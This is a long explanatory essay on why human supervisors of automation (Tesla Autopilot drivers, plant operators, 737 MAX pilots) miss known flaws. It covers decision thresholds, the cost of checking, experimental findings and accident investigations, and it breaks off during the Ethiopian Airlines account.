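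Telling people that an aid makes mistakes does not reliably stop them from following it. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes experiments by Skitka and others in which participants learned that an automated aid was not completely reliable but all the other instruments were. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

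When a supervisor's instruments are never wrong, following an aid that contradicts them is plainly a mistake. In most real jobs the supervisor's own reading is fallible too, so a good aid deserves considerable weight. Suppose there are two equally likely diagnoses and the aid picks the correct one 95% of the time. Its advice favours the diagnosis it picks by 19 to 1 (0.95 / 0.05), so the supervisor should overrule it only if their own independent evidence favours the other diagnosis by more than that. If the supervisor knows that the aid is right only half the time for one type of fault, the ratio for that type is 1 to 1 and the advice is worthless. To benefit from knowing this, the supervisor has to notice that the present case is of that type, even though the advice appears as confident as ever.

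### How much evidence to ask for

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, gives a rule for deciding when to intervene on uncertain evidence. A supervisor sees something ambiguous, such as a slight movement of the steering wheel, and can either step in or wait. Stepping in is the better choice when

P(failure | evidence) × cost of a miss > P(no failure | evidence) × cost of a needless intervention

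where P(failure | evidence) is the probability that the system is failing, given what the supervisor can see. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this into a condition on how strong the evidence must be:

P(evidence | failure) / P(evidence | no failure) > [P(no failure) / P(failure)] × [cost of a needless intervention / cost of a miss]

The left side measures how much more likely the evidence is if the system has failed than if it is working normally. The right side is the threshold, which depends on how common failures are and how bad each kind of mistake is. For simplicity, the rule leaves out any downside of correct decisions.

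Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless intervention. If the system fails once in 1,000 occasions, the threshold is 999 × 1/100, or about 10, so the supervisor should act only when the evidence favours a failure by at least 10 to 1. If the system fails once in ten occasions, the threshold is 9 × 1/100, or 0.09, and the supervisor should act even when the evidence favours normal operation by as much as 11 to 1.

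These thresholds strongly affect how many failures a perfectly rational supervisor would miss. Suppose the evidence varies randomly along a bell curve, and a failure shifts the curve by two standard deviations. With a threshold of 10, the supervisor misses 56% of failures and intervenes needlessly on about 1.6% of normal occasions. With a threshold of 0.09, a supervisor with the same eyesight and concern for safety misses 1.4% of failures and intervenes needlessly on 58% of normal occasions.

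Knowing about a specific flaw should also change how much evidence a driver requires. A car may wander out of its lane at one junction in 1,000 overall, but on one morning in ten at the junction where the driver has seen it happen before. The driver should use a threshold of 0.09 there and 10 elsewhere. A driver who knows about the junction but still judges the car by its general record will require about 110 times as much evidence there as they should.

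The driver at the bad junction should take the wheel without waiting for evidence. Evidence that points neither way has a ratio of 1, which is above the threshold of 0.09. With these stakes, drivers should take over every time wherever the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 101. This is why it makes sense to tell them to steer through the junction themselves.

When an aid normally alerts people to problems, its silence is evidence that nothing is wrong. If it flags nine out of ten real problems and seldom raises false alarms, its silence makes a problem roughly ten times less likely. A supervisor can then reasonably want stronger signs of a problem before acting without an alert. Alberdi and colleagues list this higher threshold, along with less thorough searching, among the ways computer support leads people to miss things. In their study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms,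 these effects could occur even among readers who said they distrusted the software. If the supervisor knows that the aid misses a particular kind of problem, applying the higher threshold to that kind is a mistake, because the aid's silence is then very weak evidence.

### When a look is not worth its cost

To check one thing, a supervisor usually has to look away from another. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this fact to object to the research on complacency. Nobody can watch everything continuously, so even a supervisor who divides their attention in the best possible way will sometimes miss a brief failure. Missing a failure therefore does not prove complacency. Moray and Inagaki argued that supervisors are complacent only if they look less often than the best schedule requires, and that researchers who have not worked out that schedule cannot say whether anyone was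 complacent.

The objection applies directly to Parasuraman's gauges. A fault that the automation missed stayed visible for ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch only half of these faults, even if they recognised every one they saw. Whether that was too rarely depends on how much the tracking and fuel tasks suffered during each glance. The instructions also favoured those tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues report that participants were told to focus on them because the gauges would be automated, and then told that they still had to supervise the automation. A participant who mostly ignored the gauges was therefore following at least the first of these instructions.

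A look is worth taking when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that there is a failure to be found, q is the chance that a look will catch it in time, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of looking. Imagine a control-room operator who could check an automated gauge once a minute. Each check interrupts other work and costs the plant $1. The chance of an unflagged failure in any minute is 1 in 10,000, a check catches nine failures in ten, and an uncaught failure costs $2,000. A check then prevents an expected loss of

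1/10,000 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $0.18

and isn't worth a dollar. Checking every minute for 10,000 minutes would cost $10,000 and save about $1,800. The operator does better never to look, and will then miss every failure.

Suppose the operator knows the gauge tends to stick just after a pump restarts, when the chance of failure rises to 1 in 200. A check at that moment prevents an expected loss of $9, so it is well worth making. The best policy is to check after each restart and at no other time. An investigator who counted only the failures missed at other times would think the operator had ignored the gauge for weeks.

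This argument is a weaker excuse for not checking when lives are at stake. If an uncaught failure costs $1 million instead of $2,000, each routine check prevents an expected loss of $90, and the operator should look every minute. The argument is also a weak excuse for the drivers in Gothenburg who looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. They had no other work to do, so the only drawback of watching the road was some boredom.

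In practice people probably don't calculate any of this. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) presents a model in which four things determine where people look: how much a display stands out, how much effort it takes to look there, how likely they think something is to happen there, and how much it matters. The last three correspond roughly to c, p and L. The first isn't part of the calculation, but it still affects where people look. A flashing light draws attention even if it is unimportant, whereas nothing draws attention to a light that stays green during a failure. A supervisor could therefore weigh effort and risk sensibly and still look in the wrong place.

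### Telling poor checking from sensible checking

To distinguish the two, researchers would have to record where people look and compare it with a schedule calculated in advance from the failure rate and the consequences of looking or not looking. Bagheri and Jamieson took a step towards this in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and applied the result to data from earlier research. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which suggests that they really were making a mistake. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency, since complacency should get worse as trust builds up.

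Their result counts against the idea that people grow more careless with every quiet minute. It is weaker evidence that people checked enough, since they could have started far below the best schedule and only partly caught up. The model also implies that the best schedule is the same however reliable the automation is. If so, the puzzling lack of difference between automation that missed two faults and automation that missed seven is little evidence of whether people were complacent.

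A supervisor who sensibly neglects a gauge should do better at other tasks, such as steering. In the 1992 experiment, the participants who caught more faults did not do significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. The others could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse at those tasks, although with 24 people a modest decline might not have shown up.

Gawron reports a similar finding from Prinzel and others, who gave 40 students a questionnaire that measures how prone people are to complacency about automation. Students with high scores were worse at both monitoring the automated task and tracking. If they had been neglecting monitoring to focus on tracking, their tracking should have been better. High scorers also tended to report being easily bored and absent-minded, so their problem may have been attention in general more than their views about automation.

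Researchers can also change one of the quantities in the calculation and see whether behaviour changes. Riley did this with an optional automated aid that sorted characters into letters and numbers and was right either 90% or 50% of the time. Students did not use it less after it had failed, and in a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it throughout the period when it was failing. With two categories, 50% accuracy is no better than chance, so continuing to use it is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, though the aid might still have freed some attention for the other task.

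Asking supervisors whether they trust the system is a poor substitute for any of these tests. Wickens notes that trust, which is an attitude, often has a low correlation with dependence, which is a behaviour. People rely on automation they distrust if they are very busy or if their employer requires it. It would be more useful to ask supervisors how often they think the system fails. Someone who believes it fails once in 10,000 occasions, when the true figure is once in 100, may be checking sensibly given that belief. Better information about the failure rate would help this person, but not someone who already knows the rate and is too busy to look.

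Making a check easier should help in either case. Wickens describes experiments with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control and used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. The aid was perfect for several blocks, then recommended a manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft too close together. Half the participants had a display that showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side, so they could see where a recommended climb would lead. The aid's first failure did much less harm in that group. The display may have made people check more often or made each check more informative, but we can't tell which from the success rates alone.

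The most direct test of whether people use their knowledge of a flaw would be to see if they check more when and where they know the system fails. A driver who watches the wheel closely at the bad junction and relaxes elsewhere is using that knowledge, even if they miss a failure somewhere else, while a driver who watches equally little everywhere is not. Parasuraman's experiments could not reveal this difference because the faults were spread evenly over the four gauges and came at unpredictable times.

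## What an earlier failure does to later checking

### The barrier at Mountain View

Walter Huang, a software engineer at Apple, commuted down US Highway 101 in a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, which steers within the lane and keeps a gap to the car ahead while the driver supervises. In Mountain View, a carpool exit splits off to the left, and a concrete barrier stands at the end of the paved wedge between the exit and the main lanes. Huang told his family that Autopilot had steered towards that wedge "many times" and that he had to take the wheel to stay in his lane, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot in Spotlight in New NTSB Reports on Crashes* (2020). The broadcaster KQED reports that he and a friend who owned the same model also discussed how a software patch had made the car veer.

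The car's records support Huang's account. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 15 days of driving data. According to *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (Wagman, 2020), Autopilot turned the steering wheel six degrees towards the wedge on 27 February 2018 while Huang's hands were on the wheel. Two seconds later, the wheel turned 1.3 degrees the other way. Claims Journal mentions another episode at the same spot on 19 March.

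Four days later, Autopilot steered left again when the car was about 560 feet and 5.9 seconds from the barrier, according to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*. The system detected no force from Huang's hands on the wheel from then until the impact, and he neither braked nor steered. The car hit the barrier at about 71 mph, and he died in hospital.

The NTSB's summary, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering into the wedge because of its limitations, and Huang not responding because he was distracted, likely by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. The NTSB also blamed the car's ineffective driver monitoring for making it easier for him to become complacent. In the last 19 minutes before the crash, the system failed to detect his hands about a third of the time and issued three alerts.

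Shepardson reports in *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* that the game on Huang's phone was active during the trip and that most players hold the phone with both hands. But the phone's logs did not show whether Huang was holding the phone or how much he was playing when the car swerved.

Huang had the highest grade of knowledge because he had corrected this flaw himself at the same spot. He also had time to intervene, since he had made the correction within two seconds in February and had nearly six in March. If he was looking at his phone, he failed at the first step, and his knowledge of the junction could not help him.

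Distraction doesn't fully explain why Huang failed to intervene, because he knew where the junction was and could have put the phone down and taken the wheel before he got there. He may have lost track of how far he had driven, thought the fault had gone away, or come to believe he could always handle the swerve. Each explanation puts the failure at a different step, and car logs can't be used to tell which is correct.

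The crash shows that someone can correct a flaw repeatedly and still die because of it, but not how often that happens. Nobody counted the mornings on which Huang corrected the swerve, and other drivers were correcting it too. ABC7 News, in *Tesla crash in September showed similarities to fatal Mountain View accident*, spoke to a commuter who had recorded his own Tesla swerving towards the same divider. Chance also affected the outcome. A crash 11 days earlier had wrecked the cushion in front of the barrier, and The Almanac reports that investigators thought Huang would probably have survived if the cushion had been working.

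### A truck on the runway, then a plane

Experiments can count how often people notice a problem as well as how often they miss it. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues (2017) had 60 non-pilots land a simulated aircraft twice at NASA's Langley Research Center. Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere.

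About ten seconds before the first touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. The screens then went blank, and participants answered a questionnaire about whether they had seen anything on or above the runway. Forty-two of the 60 (70%) missed the truck. They then flew the same landing again, and this time a small plane flew into the space above the runway. Thirty (50%) missed the plane, and 27 missed both the truck and the plane.

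The results depended heavily on how much of the flying people did themselves. Each group had 20 members.

| Participant's job | Missed the truck | Missed the plane | Missed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the automation fly | 17 (85%) | 9 (45%) | 9 |
| Steer, while automation held the speed | 10 (50%) | 7 (35%) | 5 |
| Steer and control the speed | 15 (75%) | 14 (70%) | 13 |

Those who only watched improved most and rated the second landing more mentally demanding than the first. Kennedy and colleagues infer that they had spare attention and used it once they had learned from the questionnaire what mattered. People flying by hand had learned the same thing but were too busy to act on it. This fits the earlier findings on engine gauges, which people monitored well until they also had to steer and pump fuel.

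However, the second landing was not a true recurrence, because the intruder was a plane instead of a truck and came from a different direction. Neither intruder was a fault in the automation, which flew without error both times. Many participants had also learned very little from the first landing, since those who missed the truck had not seen the danger and got only a question about the runway.

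Some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with the truck. Everyone had flown the first landing before the second, so practice, or a plane that was easier to spot, could explain part of it. With 20 people in a group, chance could also explain some of the difference between the watchers and the hand-flyers. The more secure result is that half the participants missed a large object in their path minutes after a questionnaire had asked them about exactly that.

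### An instrument that fails three times

Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, studied something closer to a real recurrence, although their participants ran a machine by hand instead of supervising automation. In their main experiment, 181 psychology students operated a simulated juice factory, mixing liquid from two tanks to make as much juice as possible without overheating it. The screen showed every temperature both as a colour and on a gauge. Each student practised with one display, then heard that the other gave the same information and that they should switch to it if they had trouble.

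The students then played three rounds. For some of them, the display they had practised with began halfway through each round to show the liquid in both tanks as cool, whatever its real temperature. The other display, a few inches away, kept working.

Of the 31 students who practised with colours and then had the colours fail, two completed the first round, five the second and 11 the third. Students who practised with gauges did somewhat better when their gauges failed: of 30, seven completed the first round, 12 the second and 15 the third. When the display they had not practised with failed, about 70% of students in each group completed the third round. So at least half of the students in each group whose practised display failed did not complete the third round, even though they had already met the identical fault twice.

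In a smaller follow-up, Youmans and Ohlsson timed each decision, expecting students to slow down while they worked out what had gone wrong. The students' pace did not change. Those who had practised with the failing colours added less liquid per turn with each round, which delayed the overheating but did not address its cause.

These students seem to have blamed their own recklessness rather than the display. They had suffered from the fault but could not name it, because people need a diagnosis to learn of a flaw from a bad experience, and nobody gave them one. Huang could recognize the fault himself, since he could feel the wheel turn and see where the car was heading.

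### Failures that people cannot overlook

Experiencing a failure helps much more when people can see that the system caused it. In the plant experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the aid's alarm missed two faults during training for half the participants, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their fault detection to make sure they noticed the misses.

In the test that followed, the alarm worked for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the people who had only heard a warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced the failure in training. When the alarm failed again three faults later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed the fault. A single real failure had helped the first group almost as much as training had helped the second. Each group had about ten people, so 18% is only two people, but the difference at the first failure is too large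 to put down to chance.

The training did not help with wrong diagnoses, and 74% of all participants accepted one at the end of the test. In an earlier study by Manzey and others, which Bahner and colleagues describe, people who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely while the alarm was silent. People apparently learn which function is unreliable and keep relying on the others.

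Learning from an earlier failure mostly helps a supervisor catch a known flaw, because the failure that recurs is the one they learned about. It becomes a problem when the same underlying fault causes a different kind of failure.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives the fullest account of a larger experiment that Reichenbach and colleagues first reported in 2010. Eighty-eight engineering students worked with a similar aid after being warned to check every diagnosis. For half of them, the first diagnosis was wrong. A student who accepted it would almost certainly find out, because the repair did not work and the alarm stayed red.

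The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail (5%). All of these students had heard the same warning, so the difference measures what seeing one failure added to the warning.

Experiencing a failure is different from getting more practice, because practice with a reliable system mostly teaches people that it is reliable. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that experts are prone to it as well as beginners.

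### When the earlier failure was of another kind

Supervisors more often encounter a failure similar to an earlier one than an exact repeat. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people each complete five drives in a Munich simulator, with one or two days between drives. The car steered and controlled its speed along a city commuting route. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but the car warned them if they looked away from the road for too long.

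For 22 of the drivers, the car worked perfectly until the last drive. The other 23 encountered five announced limits in every drive, for example at certain junctions or in heavy rain. A message and a sound prompted them to take over, and the system switched itself off four seconds later.

Near the end of the fifth drive, both groups met a hazard they had not seen before, a construction barricade blocking the lane with a 10 km/h speed limit sign 50 metres in front of it. The car did not respond to either, and its display still showed the automation as active. A driver who passed the sign at 30 km/h had just under six seconds before hitting the barricade.

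| | Had met announced limits (23 drivers) | Had met none (22 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not intervene before the sign | 15 | 19 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 4 | 8 |
| Collided | 1 | 2 |

Drivers who had encountered the system's limits reacted significantly sooner than those who had not. In a random pair with one driver from each group, the driver who had encountered limits would react sooner about two-thirds of the time. Because there were so few drivers, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly half to five-sixths of the time.

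Nkusi and colleagues thought announced limits might make drivers perform worse by teaching them to wait for an announcement. On average, this did not happen. But drivers who had encountered limits spent more time looking at the instrument display, where the messages appeared. Nkusi and colleagues count this as better monitoring. It could also mean that some drivers were watching for the next message, which would not have helped them with the barricade.

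Participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, which came from separate studies in the spring and autumn of 2024. The second group had more daily drivers (35%, compared with 14%) and already trusted the system less before the first test drive. Some of its advantage at the barricade may therefore have existed from the start.

If the effect is real, it was broader than the one in Bahner's plant, where experience with the alarm did not improve how people handled diagnoses. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the car, an announced limit and a silent failure both require the driver to look at the road and take the wheel, so practice with one also prepares the driver for the other. In the plant, watching the gauges while the alarm is silent is a separate task from testing a diagnosis.

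### How long the caution lasts

Manzey and colleagues describe two opposing feedback loops that operate after a failure. Every time the aid is right, people trust it a little more and check it a little less. Nothing bad happens, which encourages them to check even less. A failure pushes trust and checking in the opposite direction, and much more strongly. After the wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, students needed about 20 correct ones to regain the trust they had lost, and they never trusted the aid as much as students who had not seen it fail.

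Over the two-hour session, students who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the other students. This gap did not close as trust recovered, so a trust questionnaire alone would have made the failure's effect seem to be wearing off while it was still affecting what students did.

Drivers behaved quite differently in *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), which tested 40 people in a motorway simulator. They could watch videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. For 20 of them, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane early in the drive, for about 20 seconds each time. Their trust fell at once, but it was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve, and it recovered fully. They looked at the road more when the failure began, then returned to the video about as quickly once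 the car drove normally again. By the end of the 15-minute drive, they were watching the road no more than at the beginning.

The difference most likely comes from the kind of checking involved. In the plant, an alarm prompted each check, which took a few clicks. The drivers had to keep watching without any prompt, which meant giving up a video. Caution may last when it is tied to a particular moment and takes little effort, but fade when it depends on staying alert. If so, a rule such as "hands on the wheel at this junction" would work better than a resolution to be careful. But this is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in their tasks, their participants and how serious the failures were.

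Some students also looked at readings without taking them in. Of the 11 who accepted the last wrong diagnosis in Manzey's experiment, five had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had just seen.

Nobody in these experiments went longer than a few days between failures. Manzey's results hint that caution fades, since none of the 22 students who had seen an early failure made the error after five correct diagnoses and two of 22 did after 20. But two people are weak evidence of a trend, and among students with no early failure the errors fell from six to three. The evidence for longer periods is mainly indirect. For example, in a four-week field trial, as summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2020), drivers became more likely to disengage the longer they used partial automation, but the trial did not look at what happens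 after a failure.

### How far the laboratory gains should reassure anyone

The experiments make a good case that people who have encountered a flaw are considerably better at catching it than people who have only read about it. That leaves open why some people still miss a flaw they have encountered, and whether those like Huang are just the unlucky few per cent.

The share is probably larger outside the laboratory, because people who have seen one failure in an experiment can guess that the experiment is about failures, and commuters have no such cue. Kennedy and colleagues point out that everyone began the second landing knowing that questions about the scene would follow. Some of the Munich drivers also seemed to look away for shorter periods in their final drive, before anything had gone wrong, perhaps because they suspected that the last session would contain a surprise.

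Failures are also frequent in laboratory studies. In Bahner's training, the alarm missed two of ten faults. A driver whose car swerves once a month goes much longer between failures than any of these participants did.

Other differences favour the driver. A swerve towards concrete is more frightening than a wrong diagnosis on a screen, and the driver may remember it longer. A driver who knows exactly where the swerve happens can also prepare for it, whereas Bahner's and Manzey's participants could not tell which fault the aid would get wrong. No study has measured the net effect of these differences. The error rates of 5% and 18% among people who had experienced a failure are best read as showing how well people can do soon after an unmistakable failure, when they half expect another.

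### A falling failure rate and an unchanged flaw

Even someone who remembers a failure perfectly can reason their way out of guarding against it. Suppose a car has failed once in 50 trips. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple formula, the rule of succession, for estimating the chance of a failure on the next trip:

estimated chance = (failures + 1) / (trips + 2)

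The formula follows from Bayes' rule if one initially treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. Adding one to the number of failures and two to the number of trips keeps the estimate above zero when a short record contains no failures. One failure in 50 trips gives an estimate of 2/52, or about 4%. After another 200 trips without a failure, the estimate falls to 2/252, or about 0.8%.

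This fall is large enough to change what a sensible driver does. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless intervention, as in the earlier example, drivers should take over whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. A driver who puts the chance at 4% should therefore take the wheel every time, but once the estimate has fallen to 0.8%, the driver should leave the car alone unless something looks wrong. The estimate reaches the threshold after 150 clean trips.

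There is nothing careless about this reasoning if every trip tests the flaw equally. But many flaws have a trigger. Suppose the car fails only where a left-hand exit has faded lane lines, and that the driver has met such an exit on just one of the 250 trips, the one that went wrong. The chance of failure on a trip is then the product of two others:

P(failure) = P(trigger) × P(failure | trigger)

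The 249 clean trips are evidence that the trigger is rare, so they lower the first factor, the chance of meeting it. They don't change the second factor, the chance that the car fails when it meets the trigger, because the car never met the trigger on those trips. The driver has seen one encounter and one failure, so the rule of succession puts the second factor at 2/3. Another thousand clean trips on roads without the trigger would not change that estimate.

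A driver who relies on the overall figure of 0.8% at a faded exit underestimates the danger by a factor of 84, but that figure matches what the driver experiences every day.

Each clean pass through the trigger lowers the estimated chance of failure. If the car fails once at a junction and then gets through it 20 times, the estimate falls to 2/23, or about 9%. Lowering it to 1 in 101 would take 199 clean passes in total, or about nine months for someone who drives to work through that junction five days a week.

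Even this assumes that the driver has identified the trigger correctly, which was hard to do in Mountain View. The Almanac reports that NTSB staff suspected faded paint along the lane but could not be sure. Jim McPherson, who reviewed footage for ABC7 News, pointed to low morning sun and a change in the colour of the pavement. If the swerve needed both worn paint and low sun, Huang would have learned almost nothing from a cloudy week of faultless driving past the barrier, although it would have felt like evidence.

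Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The same event belongs to many classes, each with its own failure rate, and the data do not determine which class to use. Software updates make the problem worse because a patch may remove the flaw, making old failures irrelevant, or introduce a new one, making old successes irrelevant. A supervisor who does not know what triggers a flaw does best to define the danger broadly, for example as the whole stretch of road, and to keep intervening there until someone has established that the flaw is gone.

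### Near misses that pass for successes

The arithmetic so far has counted every failure as a failure, but people do not always do so. A near miss is a failure that did no harm, either because of luck or because someone caught it, and people may remember it as a failure or as a success.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to evaluate the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. People judged the lucky manager nearly as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover on through dangerous weather. Those who knew of earlier near misses were more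 willing to take the risk.

In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that a near miss reassures people if they think of it as a disaster that did not happen, but makes them more careful if they think of it as a disaster that almost happened. This helps to explain why failures in the plant made students more cautious, since a red alarm that stays on after a repair clearly looks like a failure.

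The near misses Dillon and Tinsley studied ended well by luck, while Huang escaped his earlier ones by taking the wheel. A successful correction is more ambiguous than a lucky escape, because it also shows that the overseer can handle the flaw. The swerve on 27 February showed that the car would steer towards the barrier and that Huang could correct it in two seconds with a small turn of the wheel. But he could do that only with his hands on the wheel and his eyes on the road, and that condition is easy to forget after enough easy corrections.

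The same ambiguity can mislead an organisation. In 2018, for example, a crew safely landed a Boeing 737 MAX with a fault that contributed to its crash the next day.

A look is worth taking when p × q × L > c. Each swerve should have raised Huang's estimate of p, the chance that there was a failure to find. But L is the loss if nobody catches the failure, and a driver who has always caught it has felt only a brief tug on the wheel. Anyone who judges L by experience like this will put it far too low, and the more reliably they have intervened in the past, the less their experience will correct them.

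## Recalling and carrying out the response in the cockpit

Huang may not have been looking at the road when his car steered towards the barrier, but the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 were paying full attention to their aircraft. The flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had published a description of the fault four months earlier, and the first officer named the right switches 35 seconds after the fault first pushed the nose down.

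The trouble in this crash came after the pilots looked, when they had to recognise the fault among several other warnings, recall the whole response and finish it while it could still work.

### How one bad sensor moved the tail

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model. During development, Boeing found that the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots adjust the stabiliser's angle throughout a flight so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. They call this trimming and normally do it with electric switches on the control wheel.

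According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS turned the stabiliser to lower the nose when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the sensor reading was still too high five seconds after they let go, MCAS lowered the nose again. It relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor failed and stayed on a high reading, MCAS kept lowering the nose even when the wing's angle was not too steep.

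Pilots could also disconnect the trim motor altogether with two cutout switches. They then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

The first fatal accident involving the fault was on 29 October 2018, when Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Its crew used electric trim against more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. A different crew had encountered the fault on the same aircraft the day before. The captain of that flight noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and disconnected the trim motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again and left it off. The crew flew on to their destination using manual trim.

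That captain had no known flaw to recall, because few pilots had heard of MCAS at the time. He worked out a response from what he saw the aircraft do. The Ethiopian crew had a published procedure but still lost the aircraft, so it is hard to blame the crash simply on a lack of information.

### What the November warnings told crews

Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive the next day (AIN, 2018). According to the directive, a faulty sensor could make the trim system lower the nose in bursts of up to ten seconds (FAA, 2018). Pilots who saw this happen, along with at least one of several listed signs, were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which meant setting the switches to cutout and leaving them there for the rest of the flight.

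A note in the warnings added that pilots could first use electric trim to take the load off the control column. Ethiopia's investigators later objected that this did not match the checklist or crews' training for a runaway stabiliser, which was to disconnect the motor immediately and do the rest of the trimming by hand. The directive also did not mention that MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so even a crew who had read it carefully would not have known that retracting the flaps could activate MCAS.

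Ethiopian Airlines sent the instructions to its pilots' tablets. Regulators had not required any formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, and the captain's last simulator check was on 1 October, before the bulletin existed. Ethiopia's investigators concluded that both pilots knew about the instructions. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, by the French investigation agency BEA, points out that the tablet system gave the airline no way to check whether anyone had read or understood them. The pilots' knowledge therefore belongs in the "told" grade.

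### Five minutes over Addis Ababa

The aircraft's recorders ran for exactly five minutes after the sensor on the captain's side failed. The times here come from the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB).

| Minutes and seconds after the sensor failed | What the aircraft did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Gave a stall warning and showed a false low airspeed on the captain's side | Lowered the nose slightly |
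| 0:12 to 0:39 | Rejected the autopilot twice, then accepted it for about half a minute | Tried three times to engage the autopilot |
| 1:16 | MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds | Pulled hard on the column, then trimmed up for two seconds |
| 1:38 | MCAS lowered the nose again | Trimmed up for nine seconds |
| 1:54 | Stopped responding to MCAS | Set the switches to cutout |
| 2:37 | Exceeded its maximum operating speed and sounded a warning | Called out the speed but left the engines at take-off power |
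| 3:03 | Stayed out of trim | Tried to turn the trim wheel by hand and could not |
| 4:27 | Regained electric trim | Switched the motor back on and trimmed up twice, briefly |
| 4:37 | MCAS lowered the nose again and a dive began | Pulled on the column |
| 5:00 | Recording ended | |

### Recognising the fault among other warnings

The flaw described in the bulletin was a stabiliser that moved by itself, but this did not happen in the first 76 seconds. The crew instead got a warning from the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when the wing is about to lose lift, and a caution light about the sensor's heating. Two messages very probably also appeared, indicating that the left and right instruments disagreed about airspeed and altitude.

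These signs called for their own procedures. According to BEA, the stall procedure and the unreliable airspeed checklist both require pilots to turn off the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine power. The captain lowered the nose, as the stall procedure requires, but left the autothrottle on and kept trying to engage the autopilot. After the second attempt he asked, in Amharic, what was going on, and nobody answered.

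The bulletin may have encouraged him. The sensor could fail at any time, and only MCAS depended on manual flight, but the bulletin described a sensor failure "that occurs during manual flight only". Ethiopia's investigators thought he might have concluded that engaging the autopilot would make the problem go away. They also offered a simpler explanation, that general guidance tells pilots to use automation to reduce their workload when something goes wrong.

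Neither pilot mentioned the two messages about disagreeing instruments. The French investigators inferred that the crew probably never saw them, much as most participants in Kennedy and colleagues' landing experiment missed the truck. According to the Ethiopian report, the messages did not appear. US and French investigators replied that the conditions for displaying them were met, and simulator tests supported this.

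The autothrottle should have reduced engine power after take-off, but the bad sensor data stopped it from doing so. There was no warning, and the only sign was that the display still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". The crew had to notice this while dealing with another failure that was setting off many warnings.

Ethiopia's investigators noted that no manual told pilots a bad sensor could affect the autothrottle in this way. The US team answered that pilots did not need to know, since they would have switched the autothrottle off if they had followed the checklist. That is a fair reply for a crew who have identified the right checklist, but this crew first had to choose between several while climbing away from the ground with the control column shaking.

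### Recalling the switches but not the trim

The first officer had only 361 hours of flying experience, and the French investigators thought the events had overwhelmed him. Even so, he twice suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The crew had remembered the main instruction in the bulletin, and after they followed it, MCAS's next command had no effect.

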